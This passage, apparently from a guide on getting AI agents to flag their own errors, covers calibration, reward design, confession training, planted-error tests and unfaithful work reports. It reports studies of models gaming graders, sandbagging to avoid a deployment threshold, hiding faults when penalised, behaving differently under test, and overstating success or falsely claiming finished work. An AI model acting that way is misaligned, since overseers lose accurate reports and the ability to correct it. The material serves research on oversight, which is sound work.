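Thresholds are just as fragile. Bakman and colleagues tested thresholds chosen to catch a given share of wrong answers. With stated confidence from Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model, the share caught was off target by 17 percentage points on average, even when the threshold came from the same trivia set as the test questions. With a threshold from maths problems, it was off by 28 points.

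### Disagreement between attempts

Reviewers can also run the agent several times and check which claims recur. *IUQ* (2026) scores a claim by the share of repeated answers that support it, then adjusts for earlier unreliable claims in the same answer. If three of eight other answers support a claim, its score before the adjustment is 0.375. A low score is a reason to flag the claim.

Eight extra reports cost eight times as much as one, and a model then has to match the claims between them. Li and colleagues compared this approach with stated confidence for two of their models. In their results, the better measures of disagreement over eight attempts had an average AUROC of about 0.82, against 0.84 for asking the model for its confidence at the end of one attempt. Disagreement did better on one of the three question sets, a collection of expert-level problems, so it may be worth the money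 for a few very important items.

The method misses errors that the agent repeats, such as misreading a table the same way every time. Different models also share mistakes. Song, whose experiments are described below, cites an analysis of more than 350 models which found that, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. The method can also raise false alarms in long reports, because a correct but minor detail may appear in only one version.

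### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Software can record these probabilities as the agent works and flag passages where several options were about equally likely. This takes almost no extra computation, but these figures are unavailable for many commercial models.

Token-based measures track uncertainty about the next token, which may be high when a model could word a true claim in two ways and low when it writes a false claim. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the best of four token-based measures had an average AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.85 for stated confidence.

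Bakman and colleagues found that an instruction to answer confidently made several methods of estimating uncertainty worse at detecting errors, especially token-based scores in GPT-4o-mini. Anyone who wants useful flags should keep such instructions out of the agent's prompt.

### Review by a fresh copy

A fresh copy is the same model in a new session that contains the finished work but not the conversation that produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code patches and rate them. When a patch was presented in a new session as something the user had supplied, the ratings separated good patches from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.92 when the model rated the patch in a follow-up message in the original session, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply as the patch.

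The model mostly inflated its ratings of patches that were wrong. Telling it that it had written the patch had little effect, so the inflation depends on where the patch appears in the conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) similarly found that older models often left errors in their own output but corrected them when a user supplied the same text.

A fresh review requires another session and a full reading of the work. Its practical advantage is less clear than it appears from Khullar's figures. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A fresh session found 27.1% of the errors and the original session found 28.3%. The fresh session raised fewer false alarms, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the original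 session, which mainly added noise.

The fresh copy also has no record of the original session's guesses and skipped tests, which are what make an agent's own flags valuable. It makes sense to ask the original session what it guessed or left undone, and to ask a fresh session to look for errors.

A copy of a model has the same gaps in knowledge as the original. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one fresh review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. The higher rate may reflect the quality of the second model, GPT-5.4, because the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone.

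Self-review can also be too harsh. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review rejected 35% of correct answers and made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family.

How much an agent finds when it reviews its own work depends on which errors it missed the first time. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that reviewing their own drafts had opposite effects on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its explanation is that Opus may already have caught most of the errors it could see, while GPT-5.5 had more left to find.

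The most discouraging results on current models fit this explanation. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judge 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. The models were right 53% of the time. The lenient ones, which included all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. No model's flags had the equivalent of an AUROC above about 0.58.

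This is far from the 0.99 in Khullar's experiment, probably in large part because the two studies used different kinds of code. Khullar's models wrote each patch in a single step. The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's study could run tests and submitted their code only when they considered it finished, so they had probably already fixed the errors that were easy to see. If so, the more thoroughly an agent checks its work before delivery, the less its flags will help find the remaining errors.

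Repeated readings catch some of the faulty programs that a single reading misses, but they also flag some correct ones. Dong's programs had also passed their visible tests, and one reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty ones. Eight independent readings together flagged 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of the correct ones.

### Uncertainty within long text

Most of the figures above concern one answer or one patch. A report contains many claims of uneven quality, so a reviewer can't tell from a single overall number where to look. The agent could mark its doubts as it writes, with phrases such as "it is unclear whether".

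In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to test this. It has about 4,000 questions that each ask for a paragraph covering a fixed set of facts, such as a film's director, release date and running time. Each fact also has its own short question. If a model got the short question wrong five times out of five, the researchers counted the fact as unknown to that model. They then asked the model for the full paragraph and told it to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of.

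All ten models expressed uncertainty about fewer than 10% of the facts they did not know. GPT-4 did so for 6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for about 1%. The doubts they expressed were often misplaced, and only 14% of GPT-4's were about facts it did not know. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but a reviewer should not take a missing hedge as a sign that a claim is sound.

Asking about each claim separately avoids relying on these hedges. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) has the model rate each claim on a 14-step scale and then recalibrates the ratings. If the recalibration fits well, a claim rated 85% has roughly a 15% chance of being wrong. An 85% rating for a whole answer could cover nine solid claims and one invented one.

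Bakman and colleagues took methods designed for short answers, adapted them to individual claims in long text, and found them less effective there. Recent models reach AUROCs of around 0.8 on single answers, but they may therefore score lower on the claims in a report.

### A sample flag request

The request below goes to a fresh session, together with the assignment, the list of items and their evidence. The agent is asked to give a probability for every item, so that reviewers can rank them all and recalibrate the probabilities later. It is asked for details on only ten, because agents tend to bury serious faults among minor ones.

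> Some of the items below may be wrong. An item is wrong if its evidence does not support it or if it does not do what the assignment asked. Search for errors first, and do not argue that the work is correct. Then give every item a probability from 0% to 100% that it is wrong, using the whole scale and avoiding ties where you can. Next, choose the ten items that most need a human check, taking into account how much harm an error would do, and list them in order. For each, give the item number, the exact sentence, line or table cell, and the probability you assigned. Say what makes you doubt it, such as an untested assumption or two sources that disagree, or write "none" if you have no specific reason. Describe the quickest test that would settle the question and the result that would show the item is wrong. Finally, list anything the assignment required that is missing from the work.

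The original session should get a shorter request for every guess, skipped test and unresolved conflict, with the numbers of the items affected.

For the Open Library patch, a good flag would list the function that builds the reply as the place and the missing field as the reason. The probability of failure would be 75%, since the bug-finding reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance of success. The check would be to search for a book with a Project Runeberg identifier and see whether the identifier appears in the reply. A reviewer could do that in a few minutes without reading the rest of the code.

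## Training an agent to report its own faults

The methods in the last section leave the model unchanged. A developer can also train the model to report its faults more readily, mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and a grader, which may be a set of tests, a person or another model, gives each attempt a score called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

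If the grader deducts points for every fault the agent admits, the agent learns not to admit faults that the grader might miss. If the grader instead gives a point for every flag, the agent scores highest by flagging every claim in a report, and reviewers can't use the flags to choose what to check. Giving points only for correct flags doesn't fix this if there is no penalty for false ones, because an extra flag might earn a point and can never lose one.

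A team that can't retrain its model can create the same incentives by accident. If it tries several prompts or models and keeps whichever produces the fewest flags, it may be selecting for agents that don't report their faults.

### Scoring stated probabilities

A better reward compares the probability the agent states with what reviewers find. Let p be the chance that an item is wrong, given everything the agent has to go on, and let q be the chance it reports. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, charges (1 − q)² if the item turns out wrong and q² if it turns out right. The average penalty is

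p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent's report affects only the term (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p, so the best report is the true probability. If an item has a 30% chance of being wrong, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 30%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 0%.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between the report and the outcome, it would average p + q(1 − 2p). For any p below 50%, this is smallest at q = 0, so the agent would do best to report no doubt about an item with a 30% chance of being wrong. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if the true probability is always the best report.

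The Brier score also rewards an agent for identifying doubtful items, but only slightly when errors are rare. In the 1,000-claim example, an agent that gives every claim a 5% chance of being wrong receives an average penalty of 0.0475 per claim. An agent that gives 37.5% to the 80 flagged claims and 2.2% to the rest receives 0.0383. Only the second agent's estimates help a reviewer, yet its penalty is less than 0.01 per claim lower. Training on material with more errors than ordinary work might give an agent a stronger incentive to look for them.

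### When a flag is worth raising

A plain flag needs a cutoff. Suppose a correct flag earns b, a false flag costs c, and leaving an item unflagged earns nothing. Flagging an item with probability p of being wrong then earns pb − (1 − p)c on average. This is positive when

p > c / (b + c).

If b and c are equal, the cutoff is 50%. An agent that gave each of the 80 doubtful claims a 37.5% chance of being wrong would flag none of them, so reviewers would not be directed to the 30 errors among them. With b = 3 and c = 1, the cutoff is 25%, and the agent would flag all 80.

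Reviewers can set b and c from how long their own checks and repairs take. If a check takes 10 minutes and a missed error takes two hours to repair later, a correct flag saves 110 minutes and a false one wastes 10. The agent should then flag anything with more than a 10/120 chance (about 8%) of being wrong. This assumes reviewers have time to check every flag.

The same formula can set when a model should answer a question at all. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule from earlier work by Kalai and colleagues in which a right answer scores 1 point, declining to answer scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

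Tan and colleagues also show that combining such rules over all possible cutoffs produces a proper scoring rule. A model trained on the combined score learns to give a probability that works at any cutoff, so reviewers can move the cutoff later without retraining the model.

### Rewarding good work as well as good reports

If the grader scores only the self-report, the agent can do best by failing on purpose, because a deliberate mistake is the easiest outcome to predict. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an honest attempt with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.24 on average if the agent reports 40% confidence, while a nonsense answer with a reported confidence of zero scores 0.

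When Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their question sets.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prevent this by adding one point for a correct answer. If a is the chance that the answer is right and the model reports it honestly, the average reward is a − a(1 − a), which equals a². This rises with a, so the answer most likely to be right earns the most. The honest attempt with a 40% chance now earns 0.16 on average, and the nonsense answer still earns 0.

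The two parts of the reward must be balanced. Tan and colleagues doubled the Brier penalty, which changes the average reward to 2a² − a. That is negative whenever a is below 50%, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. On one set of questions with some source passages missing, accuracy fell from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard questions and from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy ones. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one maths set but barely changed on another. With the original penalty, accuracy on these sets stayed close to that of training for correctness alone.

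Plain flags have the same loophole, because an agent that earns b points for each correct flag can plant errors and flag them. Suppose a correct item earns r points, a false flag loses c points, and an honest attempt has probability p of being wrong. An honest attempt that the agent flags earns (1 − p)r + pb − (1 − p)c on average, and a planted error earns b. The honest attempt earns (1 − p)(r − b − c) more, so the agent gains nothing by planting errors as long as r is at least b + c. With b = 3 and c = 1, a correct item has to earn at least 4 points.

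### Results of calibration rewards

Training for reasoning usually rewards only correct answers, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues compared this kind of training with training on their combined reward, using Qwen2.5-7B, another small model. They trained it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages from two thirds of the questions. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

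| | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC on HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC on other sets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The combined reward barely reduced accuracy and removed nearly all the miscalibration on familiar questions. It also gave the model some ability to rank its answers, whereas a model trained for correctness alone ranked them no better than chance. But the calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

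Training with the combined reward improved calibration far more than prompting did. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

A separate checker may sometimes judge a model's answers better than the model itself does. In a second experiment on maths, Damani and colleagues trained another copy of the model to predict which answers were right. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.78 on maths, compared with 0.67 for the stated confidence of the model trained with the combined reward. The checker's advantage disappeared on other subjects.

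Calibration training does not stop confidence scores from bunching together. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods on Qwen3-8B and found that the models still gave only a handful of different scores. After one kind of calibration training, the model gave half of its answers to programming problems its highest confidence score.

Their solution is to reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and use the relative probability the model assigns to them instead of asking it to write a number. This gave 372 usable cutoffs in maths and 932 in programming, compared with 10 to 22 for the trained models that wrote out a number. When they kept the 80% of maths answers with the highest confidence, 96.2% were right, against 91.0% for Damani's method. Part of that gain comes from the model answering more questions correctly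 overall. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities.

Other researchers are refining the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, keeps the combination of correctness and Brier score but also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

All of these experiments posed questions one at a time, and each question had a known answer. A research report has no answer key, so someone would have to check many of its claims before a developer could train on them.

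### Confession training

OpenAI has tried a form of training that needs no answer key, described in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026). After the model answers, it is asked for a confession that lists the objectives a good answer should have met, analyses whether its answer met each one, and sets out any uncertainties or judgement calls. Another model, the judge, scores the confession only for honesty.

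The confession does not affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward it earned and can earn more by admitting that it cheated. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where people can turn themselves in and still keep the proceeds.

A model that can fool the grader of its answer could also fool the judge of its confession. Barak and colleagues accept this, but argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the reward.

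Suppose a genuine solution to a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The trick earns more reward on average, so training favours it. When the model then has to report whether it cheated, denying the trick might also work half the time. But the model can easily show how the trick works, and the judge only has to verify that. If the judge accepts a true confession more than 50% of the time, confessing earns more on average than denying. At an acceptance rate of 90%, for example, a true confession earns an average of 0.9 and a denial 0.5.

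So even an unreliable judge is enough if it accepts true confessions more often than false denials. That is plausible for blatant cheating, where the evidence is short and clear. It is much less certain for a subtle flaw in a long argument, because the judge may not follow the confession and may rate "no problems found" as just as convincing. Barak and colleagues present the argument as a hypothesis to test.

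### How well confessions have worked

One experiment tested it with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words, such as a chef's letter that alternated between 12-word and 18-word sentences. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge often accepted the number as correct.

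As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. The same weak model judged the confessions, but they became more accurate and eventually reported almost every failure. In the chef example, the confession marked the word-count objective as not met, even though labels in the letter indicated that it was met.

This is good evidence that a weak judge can still train honest confessions. But a wrong word count is among the easiest faults to verify once someone points it out. The same task was also not run without confession training, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from it.

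In another analysis, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training on a range of tests unlike the training tasks, each designed to detect a particular kind of bad behaviour. When the behaviour had occurred, the trained model was much more likely to admit that its answer had failed an objective, whereas the untrained model more often said it was unsure. Training made little difference when the behaviour had not occurred, so the model did not start confessing to everything.

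The trained model may have become more honest, or just more thorough. Either is an improvement for someone who wants to find errors. The difference matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model would hide something on purpose.

On a test for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, fewer of the model's confessions counted as full admissions after training. The model had information that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers to stay below that threshold. When Barak and colleagues read the confessions, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid the threshold. These confessions would help a reviewer find the wrong answers but not the motive behind them.

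An alternative to confessions is to have a monitor, usually another model, look for signs of trouble in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the confession, either in addition to the reasoning or instead of it. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though in some cases confessions helped. The comparison was not ideal for confessions, because several of the tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which isn't necessarily a fault to confess.

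Barak and colleagues see confessions and a model's written reasoning as complementary. Confessions still work when a model writes no reasoning, and they may remain useful if future models reason in ways people can't read. Written reasoning may reveal problems that the fixed format of a confession leaves out.

### Faults the model cannot recognise or explain

A reward for honesty cannot make a model report an error it does not recognise. Barak and colleagues found that their model was less likely to confess when it was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. This seriously limits self-flagging, since most errors in a report are probably honest mistakes, like the misread table in the earlier example.

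Calibration rewards can help a little here. An agent may learn from many graded examples that the figures it copies from complicated tables are wrong 10% of the time. It can then report that probability even if it can't tell which figures are wrong. It can only do this for the kinds of error that the graders caught.

An agent may also detect that something is wrong without being able to say what. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied this in early work at OpenAI, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained models on human-written critiques of short summaries, then had people look for flaws in summaries with or without eight critiques from the model. People with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone.

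The writers of some summaries had deliberately hidden a flaw in them. Readers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the critiques. The summary's writer considered 71% of readers' criticisms valid with help and 73% without, so the critiques did not mislead readers into making many more false complaints. However, most of the extra flaws readers found with help were minor. Later researchers have built similar critics to help people review code.

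Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between detecting a flaw and stating it. They had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In one, they took the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged how serious the criticism was, and the researchers took the answer with the less serious criticism. If the model's ratings pick better answers than its critiques do, the model has information that its critiques leave out.

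The ratings picked better answers than the critiques did for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap was about the same in small and large models. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes the problems missing from the critiques as ones that models "can't or don't articulate".

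Some of what an agent knows about the quality of its work may be impossible to state as a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor, and give a summary a low rating without finding anything wrong with it. A reviewer should therefore collect a probability for every item, even when the agent can give no reason for it. This information is lost if the agent may flag only the items it can explain.

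### Faults nobody asks about

A confession covers only the objectives on its list. If neither the request nor the model lists a requirement, such as using the same currency throughout, a truthful confession can still miss a failure to meet it. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly when answering the questions people ask, but not about things they did not know to ask.

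*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) partly solves this by training a model to answer any question about its own behaviour. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an observer role alongside its usual assistant role. The observer answers questions about what the assistant did or would do if the request were different. Its training data came from the assistant's real responses rather than the assistant's descriptions of itself.

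The researchers then tested the observer on faults it had not trained on, such as claiming to have run code that never ran, or changing an answer to please the user. It averaged an AUROC of 0.907. The untrained assistant scored 0.776 on the same questions, and a more capable outside model that read the transcript scored 0.828. Two larger models that trained on the same data as the observer scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that a model has information about its own work that an outside reader lacks, which is the main reason to ask an agent for flags.

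The test of cheating on programming tasks had only 40 cases, and all the questions had yes-or-no answers. The paper did not test whether the observer's longer explanations were accurate. Someone still has to think of what to ask, but a reviewer who becomes suspicious halfway through a report can ask a new question without retraining the model.

Training can also carry over to questions unlike those in the training data. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained models on 770 examples of admitting factual mistakes. When questioned, these models also admitted to hidden goals that the researchers had put in their instructions. The models could already see those goals, so the result concerns their willingness to report a known fact, not their ability to find an unknown error.

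*Introspective Oversight* recommends against training an agent by penalising the faults it reports, because the assistant could learn to behave in ways that the observer, the role that reports faults, does not detect. Both roles share the same weights, and training the observer had already changed the assistant. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a separate add-on that is switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter then can't change how the main model behaves, but penalising the main model for what the reporter reveals would still create an incentive to hide faults.

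## Testing how many real errors the flags catch

A good prompt or honesty training can improve an agent's flags, but a reviewer still won't know how many errors the flags miss. Published results are a poor guide because they vary widely. Models that judged code ranked bad patches almost perfectly in one of the experiments above and did little better than chance in another. A team that wants to rely on flags has to test them on its own kind of work, using items whose errors it already knows. These can be past work that people have checked in full, work with planted errors, or both.

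### Building a test from checked work

The best test material is past work by the same agent on the same kind of task. Before seeing any flags, people should check every item, including those that look safe, and record the type and likely harm of each error. Checkers who know which claims the agent flagged will probably look harder at those and find more of the errors there, which makes recall seem higher than it is. The agent then flags the work with the same request, evidence and tools as in ordinary use.

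Even a full check misses some errors. If checkers find 50 errors and the agent flagged 30 of them, measured recall is 60%. If the checkers and the agent both missed another 10 errors, true recall is 50%. Having a second person independently check part of the work gives some idea of how large this gap is.

The test set also needs to include good work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and human experts rejected both finished papers too. A reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. Because the experiment included no acceptable paper, the researchers could not establish how accurate the self-reviews were.

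People who tune a flag request should use one half of the checked work for tuning, then measure recall once on the other half. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements. On ten of the tasks, the coding agents could practise on two sample cases, and the researchers tested the result on six hidden ones. Eleven attempts scored at least 90 out of 100 in practice but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One attempt just hard-coded the two samples. A flag request can fail in the same way if people keep rewording it until it catches the errors in front of them.

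A useful test requires checking many claims. If 5% of claims are wrong, 1,000 claims contain about 50 errors. If the agent flags 30 of those errors, the 95% interval for its recall, the share of errors it flags, runs from 46% to 72%. With 200 errors and the same share flagged, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%, but finding 200 errors requires checking about 4,000 claims, which takes nearly 670 hours at ten minutes each.

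These intervals also assume that the agent catches or misses each error independently. If one misread table caused 15 of the 50 errors, recall could change by 30 percentage points depending on whether the agent noticed the misreading. It is safer to report recall twice, once counting every wrong claim and once counting all errors with a shared cause as one.

### Recall at the review budget

An agent can achieve high recall by flagging more items than anyone has time to check. Suppose a second agent flags 200 claims in the 1,000-claim report and 40 of them are wrong. Its recall is 80%, compared with 60% for the agent that flagged 80 claims. But if reviewers can check only 100 claims and the flags aren't ranked, they will check half of the second agent's flags and find about 20 errors. They would find 30 by checking all of the first agent's flags.

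Tests should report recall at the real review budget, which is the share of all errors that fall within the items reviewers would reach. If the agent ranks its flags and the budget is 100 items, recall is the number of errors in the top 100 divided by the total number of errors. Repeating the calculation for 50 and 200 items shows what a smaller or larger budget would achieve.

The self-reviews of the two AI-written papers listed the decisive flaws among many minor ones, so the order of the comments matters. For example, an expert thought a measure in one paper might be circular, and the agent had also asked in its last self-review how a fixed word list could measure wordiness rather than topic. A test that ignored order would score this review highly, but recall within the first few comments could be much lower. The ranking also mattered to the agents, since they mostly responded to serious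 criticism by adding caveats.

Precision needs adjusting before anyone applies it to live work, because it depends on how common errors are. If r is recall, b is the base rate and f is the share of correct items that the agent flags, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

In the 1,000-claim example, r is 60%, b is 5% and f is 50/950, or about 5.3%, which gives a precision of 37.5%. With the same r and f, precision would be 92% on a test set where half the items were wrong. A team that tests on a set with extra errors should take r and f from the test, but use the error rate in its real work for b.

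A single recall figure can also hide low recall on serious errors. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors are minor and 10 are serious, and the agent flags 28 of the minor ones and 2 of the serious ones. Its overall recall is still 60%, but its recall on serious errors is 20%. With only ten serious errors in the test, the 20% figure is very uncertain, with an interval from about 6% to 51%.

The same applies to types of error. Fox and colleagues tested AI judges on clinical notes and found that the judges detected wrong facts well and missing facts badly. The researchers then tried five kinds of remedy, such as taking several votes or having an optimiser rewrite the prompt. Each remedy shifted the balance between omissions the judges missed and false alarms, but none made the judges good enough at telling complete notes from incomplete ones. Someone who looked only at recall might mistake one of these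 shifts for an improvement, so the results for each type of error should include false alarms.

### Comparing the flags with simpler methods

The agent's flags should at least beat random checking, which finds 5 errors per 100 checks in the 1,000-claim example. A harder test is to compare them with flags from a different model that sees only the finished work. If that model's flags catch as many errors, the agent's flags may reflect only general knowledge of where AI systems tend to go wrong.

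A model's apparent self-knowledge can easily turn out to be general knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The study covered nine sets of tests and twelve model setups. They scored the predictions by correlation with what each model did, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

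| What the prediction came from | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, averaged, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

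Seeing the exact questions improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. It also introduced a bias, with models predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Predicting behaviour is a different task from finding errors in finished work, and the trained observer in the previous section did beat outside readers. Still, if an agent flags every long calculation because long calculations often go wrong, any model could do the same. Such flags can be useful, but a team might get them more cheaply or reliably from another model. Given the bias, it may also be worth testing whether it helps to ask the agent where a typical AI agent would have gone wrong in this work.

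### Planting errors

Planted errors are mistakes that a tester inserts on purpose. Planting them takes much less work than searching thousands of claims for natural errors, and the tester can plant as many serious ones as the test needs.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a well-controlled test in which an AI reviewer checks short drafts that give revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Each draft has no errors or one wrong figure, which may come from an earlier period, cover the year to date instead of the quarter, belong to another company, have two digits swapped, or use the wrong numerator. The correct figures come from company filings published after the developers had collected the models' training data, so the reviewer can't recall them. It has to look up each line of a company's accounts separately, and software counts the lookups. Nine lookups cover every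 line, so the count shows whether the reviewer approved a draft without checking it all.

Most of these planted errors are realistic because they put a genuine number in the wrong place, which was the most common fault among unsupported numbers in the AI-written papers described earlier. Carelessly planted errors are much easier to spot than real ones. If a tester changes one figure in a finished report, the total below it no longer adds up and the summary still gives the old value. But when an agent misreads a source, it usually carries the wrong figure through the total, the chart and the conclusion, so nothing in the report looks inconsistent.

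The resulting bias can be large. Suppose an agent flags 80% of easy errors and 10% of hard ones. If 80% of the planted errors are easy, its recall in the test is 66%. In real work, the agent may have fixed most of the easy errors before delivery. If only 20% of the remaining errors are easy, its recall is 24%.

To make planted errors more realistic, a tester can corrupt the source material before the agent starts, for example by changing the unit label in a table. The error then spreads through the report as a natural one would. This works only if the agent has some way to notice the error, such as a second source with the right unit. Testers can also plant errors in work that people have also checked in full, and compare how often the agent flags planted and natural errors. If it flags 70% of the planted errors and 40% of the natural ones in the same reports, the planted errors are too easy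 to catch.

Errors planted after the work is finished test how well a fresh copy of the agent reviews the work, but not whether the original agent reports what it left undone. The original agent didn't make these errors, so its session has no record of a guess or a skipped check that might have caused them.

To test that, a team can plant an obstacle instead of an error. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, all now old, on 200 tasks in which something was broken or missing. In some, the agent had to answer from a file that none of its tools could open. The models failed to report this in 27.5% to 97.5% of cases and usually gave a plausible answer anyway. In others, a readable file with a similar name sat beside the unreadable one. In 90% of these cases, one model used the wrong file without mentioning it. Telling the agents not to do this helped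 only a little.

Impossible tasks work the same way. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of attempts. In all these tests, the tester knows in advance what an honest flag would contain, and the agent has encountered the problem. A missing flag therefore suggests that the agent was unwilling to report the problem or did not think it worth reporting. It is weaker evidence about mistakes the agent never noticed.

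Planted errors can test the human reviewers too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions and wrong facts at similar rates. The physicians were reading without flags, and a precise flag should help. But if an agent flags 60% of errors and reviewers confirm 70% of those, the whole process catches only 42%.

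### When an agent suspects a test

An agent that suspects a test may flag more carefully than it does in ordinary work, which would make its measured recall too high. A planted error that looks artificial could make the agent suspicious. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the report Anthropic published with that model and Mythos 5, describes the rates at which Mythos 5 recognises tests and reasons about being graded as "significant, and not always verbalized". Searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks about a test will therefore miss some cases.

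The best precaution is to make the test look like ordinary work by sending test items through the usual queue with the usual instructions, file names and tools. Someone must remove any planted errors before people use the results.

A team can also compare how often the agent flags claims in tests and in live work, without knowing where the live errors are. Suppose it flags 80 claims per 1,000 in tests but only 30 per 1,000 in similar live work. If the live work also contains 50 errors per 1,000 claims, the agent could match its measured recall of 60% only if all 30 flags marked real errors. Similar flag rates are less informative, since the agent might flag the same number of claims but choose them less carefully. Asking the agent whether it behaves differently in tests is unlikely to give a reliable answer, because models predicted their own behaviour poorly in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

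### False claims in agents' work reports

A work report is the agent's own account of what it did, checked and found. A reviewer would expect it to mention unfinished work or an untested feature, so an agent that writes "done" without justification has in effect left out a flag.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the claims in 435 work reports by coding agents with records of what the agents had done. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. At least one claim was false or unsupported in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained two or more such claims. The developers chose to publish their logs, so the rate may be different inside companies.

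To learn what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user disputed them.

| Kind of problem | Share of disputed claims | What a reviewer should compare the claim with |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The full list of required results, and the conditions the agent tested |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The complete output of the command or check |
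| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A test that separates this cause from other possible ones |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The exact file, version and destination |

(Some claims fall under more than one heading.) These are errors that users noticed, so subtler ones may be underrepresented.

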